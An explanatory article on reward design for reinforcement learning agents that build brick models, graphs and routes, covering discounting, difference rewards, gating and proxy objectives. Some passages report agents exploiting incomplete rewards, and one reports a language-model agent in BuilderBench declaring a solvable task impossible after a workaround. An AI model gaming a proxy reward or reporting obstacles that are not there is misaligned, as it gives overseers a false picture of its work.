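# Reward Design and Reward Shaping for Agents That Learn to Build Combinatorial Objects

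## How an agent learns to build an object piece by piece

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback on its actions. Reward design is the choice of that feedback, and reward shaping means changing or adding to it so that the agent learns the task more easily. Both need more care when the agent must build a combinatorial object, which is made of discrete parts that fit together under fixed rules, such as a brick model, a packing, a graph, a molecule or a mathematical expression. The agent adds one piece at a time, and there is usually a clear measure of the object's quality only once it is finished. But an agent that gets no feedback until the last piece tends to learn slowly, so designers often score the intermediate steps as well.

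### The basic terms, on a tower of four bricks

Suppose an agent has to copy a target shape using 2×4 toy bricks, which have two rows of four studs. The target is a tower of four bricks stacked squarely, and the first brick is already in the right place. The agent bases each decision on the *state*, which consists of the bricks laid so far, called the *partial object*, and a description of the target. An *action* is the placement of one brick. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in each state. In current systems, a neural network computes the policy. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. One run from the first brick to the last is an *episode*.

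*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's aim as finding the policy with the highest expected *return*. If three placements bring the rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 1 a distant reward counts as much as an immediate one, while at γ = 0.5 a reward ten steps away is multiplied by less than a thousandth, which makes the agent short-sighted.

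A common measure of how well the copy matches is *intersection over union* (IoU), the volume that the building and the target share divided by the volume that at least one of them occupies. With cells one stud square and one brick high, each brick fills 8 cells and the tower fills 32. A perfect copy scores 32/32, or 1. If the agent places the top brick one stud too far along, six of its cells still fall inside the target and two stick out, so the score is 30/34, or about 0.88. If it instead misplaces the second brick this way and places the third and fourth correctly, the score is also 30/34. The agent cannot remove the second brick afterwards, and adding more bricks would not raise the score.

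An agent learns over many episodes. *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Garmendia, Ceberio and Mendiburu, 2026) describes the predominant training scheme for combinatorial problems as a policy gradient method that compares the return that followed each action with a baseline, an estimate that does not depend on the action. Actions whose returns exceed the baseline become more probable, and the rest become less probable.

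### Combinatorial construction

*Brick-by-Brick* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term *combinatorial construction* and framed brick building as a reinforcement learning problem. The agent sees only images of the target, not its full three-dimensional shape. It gets one image of a handwritten digit in the simplest task and three views of an object in the others. It starts from a single brick, attaches one new brick per step to a brick already in place, and stops when it has used a fixed number of bricks. Bricks may not overlap.

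Chung and colleagues represent the partial object as a graph. Each node is a brick described by four whole numbers: three coordinates for its centre and a 0 or 1 for the direction of its long side. An edge links two bricks joined by their studs and records how their positions and directions differ. Because the edges hold relative positions, the network can more easily treat an arrangement of bricks the same way wherever it is.

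To add a brick, the agent first picks one that is already in place, called the pivot. It then picks an offset, which sets where the new brick sits relative to the pivot and whether the two are parallel or crossed. Splitting the action this way helps because the number of possible placements grows with the building, while the list of offsets stays the same length. One 2×4 brick can sit on another in 3 × 7 = 21 parallel positions and 5 × 5 = 25 crossed ones, or 46 in all (Durhuus and Eilers, 2005, *On the entropy of LEGO*). There are as many positions underneath, so the list has at most 92 offsets.

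A building of t bricks offers up to 92t nominal placements. Many collide with existing bricks, and the work of checking every candidate against every brick grows with the square of t. Chung and colleagues therefore train a separate network to predict which placements are illegal, and use an action mask to remove those placements before the agent chooses.

Six 2 x 4 LEGO bricks can form 915,103,765 different buildings, according to Durhuus and Eilers. This count ignores colour and treats two buildings as the same if one can be shifted or turned to match the other. It replaced an older company figure of 102,981,500, which covered only towers six bricks high and was four short even for those. For eleven bricks, Eilers (2026), in *Efficient counting of 2 x 4 LEGO brick buildings*, computed 8,364,925,094,730,088,313 buildings. An agent's search is in one respect even larger, because it can reach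 the same building by placing the bricks in many different orders. The published experiments were more limited than these numbers suggest. Chung and colleagues allowed only 6 offsets for the digits, 16 for randomly assembled objects, and 32 for the airplanes, monitors and tables of their hardest task, where the limit stayed below 60 bricks.

*Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to build with bricks by reinforcement learning on the assemblies it produced. *Brick-Composer* (2026) used a model that handles images and text to select and place one brick per step. In *DailyBrick* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) and *BrickWright* (Pun, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote programs that generate the brick model. With a toolkit that detects collisions and floating parts, *BrickWright*'s agents produced valid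 models for all 512 test prompts, while agents without the toolkit did so for 9% to 69% of prompts. Writing programs this way requires no training on bricks, but for systems that are trained on the building task, the reward still determines what they learn.

### Other objects of the same form

Agents can build many other objects piece by piece, as they do with bricks. In the knapsack problem, the agent puts items into a bag of limited capacity. Each item leaves less room for others, so the set of allowed moves shrinks until nothing fits. In brick building, the set mostly grows because each new brick adds studs. An agent can also build a graph one node or edge at a time, or a molecule one atom at a time, where each atom can form only so many bonds. It can build an expression one symbol at a time, where a plus sign opens two places that the agent must fill and a number fills one. Some construction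 tasks mix discrete and continuous choices. In *Learning to build covering structures with continuous adjustments* (Vallat, Kamgarpour and Parascho, 2026), the agent selects a block and then fine-tunes its position.

In all of these tasks, early choices limit later ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) study the knapsack problem and routing problems in which the agent also decides which stops to visit, in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. They note that the first stop on a route can change which solutions remain possible and how good the best of them is. At worst, the agent reaches a *dead end*, a partial object from which no allowed step leads to a good finished object.

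An agent that builds from scratch cannot undo such a mistake, but one that improves a complete solution often can. Garmendia and colleagues distinguish these two settings. In the constructive setting, the state holds a partial solution and each action adds a component. In the improvement setting, the agent starts with a complete solution and keeps changing it, for example by moving a node of a graph from one group to another, until no change helps or time runs out.

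An agent that improves an existing solution has a finished, valid solution at every step, so the designer can measure its quality before and after each change and reward the agent for the improvement. When an agent constructs a solution piece by piece, the designer can measure true quality only at the last step. To reward the agent earlier, the designer must first decide how to score an unfinished object.

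### The objective and the reward

The *objective* is the measure of a finished object that the designer cares about, and the reward is the number that trains the agent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when rewards can express goals, separates the designer, who has the goal, from the agent, which learns from the reward, and allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. This is the case in Brick-by-Brick, where the reward depends on the full three-dimensional target but the agent has only the pictures.

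In practice the two measures often differ because the designer cannot write the objective down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses one function for the designer's preferences and another for the proxy that the agent optimises, because preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly. Even the brick tower has this problem, since someone who wants a tower presumably also wants it to hold together, and IoU does not measure that. A perfect copy of the four-brick tower is a vertical stack, with each brick resting on just one other. Xu and colleagues point out that a structure can fill the right cells and still consist of such stacks, which are weak.

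A reward can differ from the objective and still be good. According to *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), countless reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, but the choice among them strongly affects how fast the agent finds it. A flawed choice may lead the agent to take steps that look good locally but draw it away from the overall goal.

### Where the reward can come

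The simplest choice is a *terminal reward*, also known as a sparse reward, which is zero at every step but the last and then equals the value of the objective. The designer doesn't have to score unfinished objects, and the agent is rewarded only for the quality of the finished one. Garmendia and colleagues write that the discount factor γ has no effect when the reward is purely terminal. This holds if all constructions take the same number of steps, because discounting then shrinks every final score by the same factor. If lengths vary, discounting favours short constructions. At γ = 0.9, the agent would learn to build something that scores 0.60 after five steps (a return of 0.39) rather than something that scores 0.95 after ten (a return of 0.37).

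A *dense reward* arrives at many or all steps. One form is the *difference reward*, the change in the object's score caused by the latest step. In the tower example, the first brick has an IoU of 8/32, or 0.25, and each well-placed brick adds another 0.25, so the agent gets useful feedback from its first placement. Chung and colleagues use a reward of this type, with a condition on how far the new brick lies inside the target. However, the designer must score unfinished objects, and the score can rank them wrongly. A partial object that matches the target well may be a bad starting point for the remaining steps.

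Designers can also create hints by hand. In *Learning to Build*, Wang, Kirschner and colleagues (2026) train an agent to stack blocks until the structure reaches certain target points without touching obstacles. A reward of +1 for a block at a target would express the goal directly, but they report that it severely slows learning. They instead use a smooth field that peaks at the targets and fades with distance. The reward for each block is the sum of the field over the area the block covers, minus a small penalty for material, so the agent is rewarded for building toward a target long before it gets there. Such a hint takes effort to design and relies on the guess that being near a target means progress. A block close to a target can earn reward even if the structure never reaches that target. Potential-based shaping limits hints to a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, but the field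 in *Learning to Build* does not take that form.

### Why a terminal reward is hard to learn from

The two faulty towers described earlier, one with its second brick out of line and the other with its top brick out of line, both earn 0.88 under a terminal reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward which placement was at fault. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a final result is the problem of *credit assignment*. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses the familiar example of chess, where the player receives +1, 0 or −1 when the game ends, and the last move alone rarely explains the result.

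With a terminal reward, the basic policy-gradient update multiplies the log-probability of the whole construction by one number. If a building's reward exceeds the baseline, the update makes all its placements more probable, including the poor ones. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that training therefore reinforces useless steps that happened to occur in successes and suppresses useful steps that happened to occur in failures. These errors average out only over many episodes, generally more for long constructions.

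The agent may also never see a success to learn from. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test called the combinatorial lock, a chain of steps in which correct choices earn no reward until the last one, while a shortcut at each step ends the episode with a smaller reward. An agent that picks between the two at random completes a chain of 5 steps once in 32 tries, and a chain of 25 steps about once in 34 million. The experimenters gave each run one successful example in advance to study credit assignment separately from this exploration problem.

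*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a related test in which a model earns a reward only if its entire output sequence is correct. One method tested, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards. Without the penalty that normally keeps its policy near a reference policy, it got 66.6% of sequences wrong at length 7 and learned nothing meaningful beyond length 8. It did substantially better with the penalty, so both the missing penalty and the all-or-nothing reward contributed to the failure.

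Both tests are harsher than most building tasks because neither gives partial credit. In the exact-match test, a single mistake loses the whole reward. In the lock, every shortcut has the same discounted return, however far along the chain the agent takes it. A final IoU reward gives nearly every finished building partial credit, and the agent can learn from the difference in score between a poor building and a slightly better one.

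This helps to explain why terminal rewards remain common in neural solvers for routing and similar problems, where even a bad tour has a length and even a bad knapsack selection has a value. Garmendia and colleagues present the terminal reward as the standard form for constructive solvers. Zhang and colleagues also score only the completed route or selection. To address the high variance and poor credit assignment of ordinary policy gradients in this setting, they compare many solutions to the same problem and give more weight to pairs whose scores differ widely. On the orienteering problem, in which the agent collects as many prizes as it can on a route of limited length, their solver exceeded the average score of Compass, a conventional search method, on problems of 100 to 2,000 locations.

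## How a score for unfinished objects misleads the learner

A score for an unfinished object helps the agent only if it predicts how good the finished object will be. That prediction can fail in five ways. A necessary step, such as laying a support or a bridge, may lower the score. A step that raises the score may lead to a dead end. The score may leave out something the finished object needs, such as stability. Discounting may make a small early gain worth more than a large late one. Clipping rewards, or setting some of them to zero, may hide losses from the agent. Several of these faults can occur together, as a calculation with the Brick-by-Brick reward shows.

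### The Brick-by-Brick reward on two routes

After each placement, Chung and colleagues reward the agent with the change in IoU if at least half of the new brick lies inside the target, and with 0 otherwise. They set the discount factor γ to 0.5 for the handwritten digits and to 0.75 for all other objects.

Suppose each brick fills 8 cells, the target has 32, and one brick is already in the right place, so the IoU is 8/32, or 0.25. The agent can continue in two ways. On the *short route*, it adds a brick that is half inside the target. The building and the target now share 12 cells and together occupy 36, so the IoU rises to 0.333. But this brick blocks access to the rest of the target, and the construction ends there. On the *bridge route*, the agent first lays two bricks entirely outside the target to reach a part it could not otherwise attach to, then lays three correct bricks.

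| Brick added on the bridge route | Shared cells / occupied cells | IoU | Change in IoU | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bridging brick | 8/40 | 0.200 | −0.050 | 0 |
| Second bridging brick | 8/48 | 0.167 | −0.033 | 0 |
| First correct brick | 16/48 | 0.333 | +0.167 | 0.167 |
| Second correct brick | 24/48 | 0.500 | +0.167 | 0.167 |
| Third correct brick | 32/48 | 0.667 | +0.167 | 0.167 |

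The bridge route produces an object with twice the IoU of the one the short route produces. The short route returns 0.083 whatever the discount factor γ, because its only reward comes immediately. The bridge route returns 0.167 × (γ² + γ³ + γ⁴), which is 0.217 at γ = 0.75 but only 0.073 at γ = 0.5. An agent that maximises its return at γ = 0.5 therefore takes the short route and builds the worse object.

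Without discounting, the agent would earn 0.5 on the bridge route, although the IoU rises by only 0.417, from 0.25 to 0.667. The extra 0.083 is the sum of the two losses that the 50% condition replaced with zeros. If the agent received those losses too, its undiscounted rewards would add up to the actual rise in IoU.

This example is only an illustration derived from the formula. Chung and colleagues did not test their reward for this fault, and they attribute their agent's failures to ambiguous target images.

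### Needed steps that lower the score

Real brick models often need bridging bricks. Studs join a brick only to the bricks above and below it, so two bricks side by side in the same layer do not hold each other. Consider a flat target one brick high, four studs wide and eight studs long, which four bricks fill exactly. Once the first brick is in place, every legal second brick goes above or below it, outside the target, and lowers the IoU from 0.25 to 0.20. If the agent lays the second brick on top of the first, across the middle of the target, it can attach the remaining three target bricks to the underside of that brick and finish with an IoU of 32/40, or 0.8. The Brick-by-Brick reward is 0 for both this bridging brick and a useless one, so the agent can learn the difference only from later rewards.

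Some structures need temporary supports while they are being built. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 target structures for a simulated robot to build from cubes. One is a leaning tower of seven cubes, with two more cubes on the floor. The robot has to put a scaffold under an overhanging cube, add counterweights, and only then remove the scaffold. It must then do the same higher up with a scaffold two cubes tall. In another task, the target specifies positions for only three of the five cubes, but the robot needs the other two to balance the overhang. A score that counts only cubes at their specified positions gives the agent no credit for placing those two correctly.

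To train agents from scratch, Ghugare and colleagues used a dense reward based on distance. At each moment they match cubes to target positions so that the total distance is as small as possible, then add up 1 − tanh(distance) over the cubes. Each term is 1 for a cube exactly at its target and falls as the distance grows. A cube that serves as a scaffold therefore earns less than it would in its final place, even though the tower cannot stand without it. Ghugare and colleagues tried six algorithms on tasks with at most four cubes, and none had any success once the tasks became more complex. They attribute this mainly to inefficient learning and weak exploration. Because all the runs used the same reward, we cannot tell from them how much the distance score contributed to the failure.

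Ghugare and colleagues also tested agents based on language models, which they did not train on this reward. In one task, two cubes must sit side by side on top of a single cube. They fall if placed in the obvious way, but turning the bottom cube by about 45° makes its diagonal long enough to support both. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had three attempts and kept notes between them. It repeatedly put an upper cube straight onto its target, although the cube fell each time. By the third attempt, it was holding one of the upper cubes in place with the gripper, and it concluded that two cubes out of three was the most anyone could achieve. Stronger models have appeared since, but the episode shows how partial success can discourage the search for a complete solution.

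Chen and Liu (2024), in *AssemblyComplete*, turned the preference for a rising score into a rule. Their agent finishes a half-built brick model, guided by a similar complete model from a library. A space of 48 × 48 × 48 cells, with eight brick types in two orientations, gives 1,769,472 conceivable placements at each step. To reduce this number, Chen and Liu filter out several kinds of placement, including bricks that would make the model less similar to the library model. If they measured similarity by IoU, this filter would rule out the bridge route, whatever the bridge made possible later. Their measure instead combines the distance between the two shapes with the number of connected parts and the density, so it may not fall where IoU does.

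The agent raised the similarity of a table from 82.5% to 98.8%, but that of a plane only from 67.7% to 73.2%. It built the plane's missing wings but left out the tail. Chen and Liu attribute this to small mismatches between the partial plane and the reference, combined with constraints on the allowed placements. They suggest that looser constraints might let the agent build the tail, though the computation would take longer. They did not test whether the similarity rule was responsible for the missing tail.

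### Gains that lead to a dead end

A poor placement can easily raise the IoU early in a construction. If h of a new brick's 8 cells fall inside the target, the IoU rises whenever h/(8 − h) is greater than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.25, even a brick with two cells inside the target and six outside raises the IoU, for example from 8/32 to 10/38, or 0.263. The condition in Brick-by-Brick removes the reward for such a brick. But a brick that lies exactly half inside the target meets the condition, and it raises the IoU of any imperfect building. It also permanently occupies four target cells, so the agent can no longer lay a correct brick that needs any of them.

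Vallat and colleagues describe the same danger in building arches. One robot places a block while another holds the free end of the structure. The agent receives a reward proportional to the target area the new block covers. If the structure collapses, the reward is −1 and the episode ends. A block that covers a lot of area can still make a collapse unavoidable several steps later, and the agent keeps collecting rewards until then. With their discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for a collapse five steps later is reduced to 0.59 of its full value when the agent places the block.

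How often an agent gets trapped also depends on how it explores. Vallat and colleagues trained two algorithms on this reward, with three runs of each. Hybrid PPO, an existing method that explores the same way in every state, got stuck in inferior solutions and never reached the maximum return. Their own method, which adapts its exploration to the state, reached a higher return. It also has separate settings for how much the agent varies the block's type and its position. When they used one setting for both, the agents chose the block type almost deterministically, and learning got stuck again.

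### Qualities the score leaves out

Even if every step that raises the score leads toward a high final score, the final object may be bad because the score measures too little. Xu and colleagues measured this effect. They trained a language model to imitate existing brick structures and then improved it by reinforcement learning with a reward in four parts. Two parts are the IoU and a penalty for overlapping bricks. The connectivity reward depends on how much of the structure is joined to its main grounded part. The interlocking reward is proportional to the share of bricks above the ground layer that rest on at least two bricks below. Xu and colleagues then repeated the training without some of these parts.

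| Reward used in training | IoU | Connectivity ratio | Interlocking score | Average number of bricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 0.907 | 0.97 | 0.722 | 216.5 |
| Without connectivity | 0.919 | 0.73 | 0.709 | 230.0 |
| Without connectivity and interlocking | 0.978 | 0.46 | 0.069 | 387.0 |

The model trained without the two structural rewards copied the shapes best but built the worst structures. It tended to fill the target with many single-stud bricks, which match the outline well but hardly hold together. Xu and colleagues scored only finished buildings, so withholding the reward until the end doesn't fix this problem.

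IoU also does not account for overlaps, because it measures whether a cell is full, not how many bricks occupy it. Before reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues' model reached an IoU of 0.813, but all of its buildings had overlapping bricks. It used 661.5 bricks on average, about three times as many as the fully trained model.

Adding the missing quality to the score can create a new flaw. *ScaffoldM3C* (2026) compares methods of planning brick structures that include scaffold blocks. One method adapts BrickGPT, a language model that generates brick structures, to place scaffolding. It achieved a higher average stability per block than the paper's own method, but it used about 42 scaffold blocks instead of 29. Scaffold blocks are stable by nature, so they raise the average. The adapted BrickGPT often put several next to each other, where they did little for the rest of the structure. The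 paper used the average only to compare methods, but an agent trained to maximise it could learn to add unnecessary scaffolding.

### How discounting favours early gains

In the two-route example, the returns are equal at a discount factor of about 0.53. Chung and colleagues used 0.5 for digits, just below this value, and 0.75 elsewhere, well above it. A longer bridge raises the break-even discount factor. If the agent needs five bridging bricks instead of two, the bridge route still ends with the better object, at an IoU of 32/72, or 0.444. But at γ = 0.75 its return is only 0.061, compared with 0.083 for the short route, so the agent would again prefer the short route.

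The sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … roughly measures how far ahead an agent looks. It equals 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 4 at γ = 0.75. The randomly assembled objects took 10 to 15 bricks. At γ = 0.75, a reward 15 steps away counts for about 1.3% of its value.

However, low discount factors reduce the influence of later placements on the credit for the current one, which removes much of the noise that makes credit assignment hard. An agent with a low discount factor loses little if nearly every good placement earns its reward at once, as may well be the case for most strokes of a digit. The loss becomes serious when the agent has to make the object worse before it can improve it. Chung and colleagues list their discount factors but don't compare them with other values, so their results do not show how much the choice mattered.

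### What a gate or a clip hides

The 50% condition in Brick-by-Brick keeps the reward from ever being negative. Every brick that meets it raises the IoU or leaves a perfect score unchanged, and every other brick earns 0. A bridge brick that lowers the IoU therefore earns 0 instead of a negative reward, which partly offsets the problem that necessary steps lower the score. Without the condition, the bridge route would return only 0.006 at γ = 0.5, and the agent would prefer it only at discount factors above about 0.67.

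The drawback is that the return no longer measures the quality of the object. Suppose the agent could build the final object of the bridge route in a different order, with the three correct bricks first and the two outside bricks last. Each correct brick would then earn 0.25 and each outside brick 0, so the undiscounted return would be 0.75 instead of 0.5 for the same object. Once the agent has collected the available rewards, it can keep adding bricks outside the target without penalty, although each one lowers the IoU. This matters in Brick-by-Brick because the agent normally has to use a fixed number of bricks, even if it has no good place left for them.

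Clipping can hide losses in a similar way. Xu and colleagues subtract 2 for each cell in which bricks overlap, up to a maximum of 10. A building with 50 such cells therefore receives the same penalty as one with five, and the model gains nothing from this term by removing 40 of the 50 overlaps. It also earns no connectivity or interlocking reward until it has removed every overlap. The clip is meant to prevent very large penalties from destabilising training. Even with it, 99% of the fully trained model's buildings had no overlaps. Xu and colleagues sampled several buildings for each target and compared their rewards, so the model could probably learn from attempts with fewer than five overlapping cells, which received smaller penalties.

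### What the Brick-by-Brick experiments found

Chung and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to decide which candidate to try next. Bayesian optimization chose one brick at a time by searching for the placement with the best IoU. It had the important advantage of access to the exact three-dimensional target, while the agent received only images. But its search was limited to 5 initial trials and 10 further steps for each brick. The researchers trained the agent three times on each task and averaged the results.

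On the digit 0, the agent achieved higher returns than Bayesian optimization on both the 400 training images and 100 unseen images. It generally did better on the other digits too. On the randomly assembled objects, its return was slightly lower than that of Bayesian optimization, and Chung and colleagues suspect this is because these objects have few bricks. The agent did better on airplanes, and they argue that the search space there was too large for Bayesian optimization's limited search.

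This comparison can't show whether looking ahead works better than greedy search. Bayesian optimization may have done badly on airplanes because it tried so few placements, and the agent's discount factors gave little weight to later rewards. The published learning curves also plot returns, which can differ from the true gain in IoU under the gated reward.

The agent captured the overall shape of most airplanes, monitors and tables, but it tended to miss details such as wings and table legs. Chung and colleagues attribute these misses to the images, because a table with three legs, or with two legs at opposite corners, can look the same as a four-legged table in all three views. They expect more complete information about the target to help, although it would be harder to obtain.

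This is a plausible explanation for the legs. They are part of the target, and the agent may attach bricks below others, so it can build them without a bridge and earn a reward immediately for each well-placed brick. Very thin parts could be an exception. If a leg were only one cell wide and two cells long, a brick placed there would have at most two of its eight cells inside the target and would earn nothing. This possibility also follows from the formula alone, and Chung and colleagues did not examine it. They discuss the ambiguity mainly for tables and do not explain the wings separately.

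*Sequential Brick Assembly with Efficient Constraint Satisfaction* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2022) later tested Brick-by-Brick on completing partly built airplanes, tables and chairs. It reached an average IoU of 0.443, against 0.194 for Bayesian optimization, which again knew the exact target. However, only 11.7% of Brick-by-Brick's results were valid, and a run stopped as soon as a new brick broke a building rule. These early stops may have lowered its score.

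Ahn and colleagues' own method scored 0.564 with the same type of brick, and all its results were valid. It learns from example building sequences instead of rewards, and its network predicts what the structure will look like eight bricks later. When they trained the network to predict only the next brick, its IoU on chairs fell from 0.534 to 0.437, and it placed about 59 bricks instead of 97. Looking further ahead helped this method, but a higher discount factor might not have helped Brick-by-Brick as much, because the two systems differ in their networks, their training and how they exclude illegal placements.

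## Paying for the change in quality at each step

The Brick-by-Brick reward is a difference reward modified by a condition that sets some rewards to zero and a discount factor below 1. Without these changes, the agent's total reward would depend only on its starting and final objects, so a necessary temporary drop in quality would not lower the total once the agent had made up the loss.

### Why the intermediate scores cancel

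Let q be a function that scores any object, finished or not. After each step, the agent receives r = q(next) − q(current). If the starting object scores q₀ and the objects after the next three steps score q₁, q₂ and q₃, the undiscounted return is

(q₁ − q₀) + (q₂ − q₁) + (q₃ − q₂) = q₃ − q₀.

Every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The same happens over any number of steps, which makes the return a telescoping sum. Since the agent cannot change q₀, it gets the highest return by building the object with the highest final score.

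With γ = 1 and no 50% condition, the agent in the bridge example gets a return of 0.083 on the short route and 0.417 on the bridge route. Each return equals the rise in IoU along that route, so the agent now does best by building the better object. The order of the bricks no longer matters, because every route to the same object has the same return.

The scores of partial objects can be badly wrong without changing which finished object earns the most, but the ranking of finished objects has to be right. The telescoping sum doesn't correct a wrong ranking, so an agent rewarded for the change in IoU still learns to ignore stability.

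### What breaks the sum

With discounting, the intermediate scores no longer cancel. Over three steps, the return becomes

(1 − γ)q₁ + γ(1 − γ)q₂ + γ²q₃ − q₀.

The three weights add up to 1, so the agent maximises a weighted average of the scores along the way. In a five-step construction, the finished object has a weight of γ⁴, which is 32% at γ = 0.75 but only 6% at γ = 0.5, where the object after the first step has a weight of 50%.

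Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, points out this failure for an agent that edits persistence diagrams, which are summaries of the shape of data. Nasrin says that to keep a discount factor below 1, the designer can either give only a terminal reward or use potential-based shaping, which puts the discount factor inside the difference.

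Gates and clips that replace negative rewards with zero also stop the step rewards from adding up to the total change in quality. They are especially risky when the agent can undo its steps, because it could make the object worse without penalty, earn a reward for restoring it, and repeat this indefinitely. Under the plain difference reward, any loop that returns to the same object earns a total of zero.

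Finally, q may be undefined for partial objects. A half-built molecule may have no measurable value for the property the designer wants, so the designer has to invent a provisional score. At γ = 1, this doesn't change the goal if the last reward equals the true objective of the finished object minus the provisional score of the object before it. If the designer scores the finished object with the provisional score too, the agent learns to maximise that score instead of the true objective.

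### What learned graph algorithms scored

Dai, Khalil and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs*, used the difference reward to train agents that solve graph problems by selecting one node at a time. They scored the empty solution 0, so the undiscounted rewards add up to the final solution's objective value.

The agent works on four problems. In vertex cover, it looks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. In maximum cut, it divides the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the greatest total weight. In set covering, it looks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. In the travelling salesman problem, it looks for the shortest round trip through all the cities.

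The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the return that will follow each action. Each update compares this estimate with the actual rewards from the next n steps plus an estimate of the return after them.

| Problem | Reward for one step | Discount factor γ | Actual rewards per update (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum vertex cover | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum cut | Change in the weight of the cut | 1 | 1 |
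| Set covering | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Travelling salesman | Change in the cost of the tour | 0.1 | 1 |

In vertex cover, the score of a partial solution is minus the number of selected nodes. The empty selection therefore has the best score, although it covers no edges. The reward works only because the episode continues until the selection covers every edge. It also gives the agent very little guidance, since every added node lowers the score by 1. A good node differs from a bad one only in how many more nodes the agent will need. In maximum cut, by contrast, the agent immediately learns from the reward how much each node changes the cut.

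For the travelling salesman problem, Dai and colleagues got better results when they reversed the sign of the reward, so that the agent earned more for lengthening the tour. They admit that this sounds counterintuitive and suggest that it shifts the focus to future rewards. At γ = 1, the reversed rewards would telescope to the length of the finished tour, and the agent would learn to make long tours. At γ = 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for only 1% of its value, so the agent mostly picks the city that lengthens the tour most right now, and the program inserts that city where it adds the least length. This resembles farthest insertion, a standard rule that adds distant cities first. Farthest insertion was also the best of the conventional methods they tried on a library of benchmark tours. The reversed reward probably worked because the discount factor was so low that the return no longer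 matched the tour length.

Dai and colleagues' agents transferred well to larger problems. After training on graphs of 50 to 100 nodes, they found vertex covers for one type of graph with 1,000 to 1,200 nodes, and these covers were on average 0.6% larger than the best known. On a network of 960 news sites and blogs, the agent found a cover of 474 nodes, one more than the optimum, while two approximation algorithms needed 578 and 666. The agents also beat an earlier learning method on most problems. That method updates its neural network only once per complete solution, but it also uses a different kind of neural network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

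According to the survey *Learning Combinatorial Optimization on Graphs* (2020), later approaches used this framework as their main baseline. Its difference reward did not become the norm for agents that construct solutions, but Garmendia and colleagues describe this type of reward as the usual choice for agents that improve a complete solution.

### Large graphs without short cycles

*Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search* (Mehrabian, Anand et al., 2023) applies the difference reward to a problem that Paul Erdős studied in 1975. The task is to find a graph with a given number of nodes, as many edges as possible, and no cycles of three or four nodes. Each action adds or removes one edge, so the agent can undo any mistake.

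One method for building graphs without 3-cycles or 4-cycles scores a graph by its number of edges minus its number of such cycles, and rewards each step by the change in score. Graphs that contain these short cycles can therefore still be scored. Removing an edge from every short cycle produces a valid graph and removes at most one edge per cycle, so no graph can score more than the best valid graph. For example, a path through four nodes has three edges and scores 3. Closing it into a square adds an edge and a 4-cycle, for a reward of 0. Adding a diagonal then creates two triangles, for a reward of 1 − 2 = −1.

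Mehrabian and colleagues call this the telescopic reward. They leave out the discount factor because the return would otherwise differ from the objective. In their experiments, the telescopic reward performed much better than a single reward at the end equal to the final score. Finished graphs rank the same under both rewards, so the advantage must come from how the agent learns. A likely reason is that their algorithm, AlphaZero, searches through possible sequences of actions and uses a neural network to estimate what follows. With the telescopic reward, the search can add up the actual gains along each sequence, and the network has to estimate only the remaining change.

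The agent still did poorly on long constructions. When it started from an empty graph, episodes lasted up to 434 steps, and its results got worse beyond about 30 nodes. Mehrabian and colleagues attribute this to the long episodes and the difficulty of exploration and credit assignment. They had more success starting from a good graph with one to four fewer nodes, which allowed episodes of only 30 steps.

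They compared this version with tabu search, a conventional method that always makes the change with the best resulting score, except that it cannot reverse its most recent changes. In effect, it picks the highest immediate difference reward. Tabu search also started from good smaller graphs, and it improved the best known results for every size from 64 to 134 nodes. AlphaZero, which started from graphs that tabu search had found, matched it on 41 of the 47 sizes from 54 to 100 nodes and fell one edge short on the other six. Learning to look ahead therefore brought no improvement over tabu search's greedy choices.

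### Uneven scores and estimated scores

Molinghen, Delecluse and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search*, train agents to choose which kind of change to try next on a complete solution. They derive the difference reward from potential-based shaping by setting the original reward to zero, γ to 1 and the potential to minus the cost. Because the original reward is zero, the shaping has no earlier goal to preserve. The return depends on the final cost because the rewards telescope to the initial cost minus the final cost.

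Molinghen and colleagues study problems in which constraint violations are penalized so heavily that every invalid solution scores worse than every valid one. Repairing a violation can therefore earn a far larger reward than any later improvement, and they conclude that differences this large call for carefully designed rewards. A simple method that usually picks the option with the highest estimated reward, and sometimes a random one, was consistently among the best on their three problems. Deep reinforcement learning became competitive only when given much more running time.

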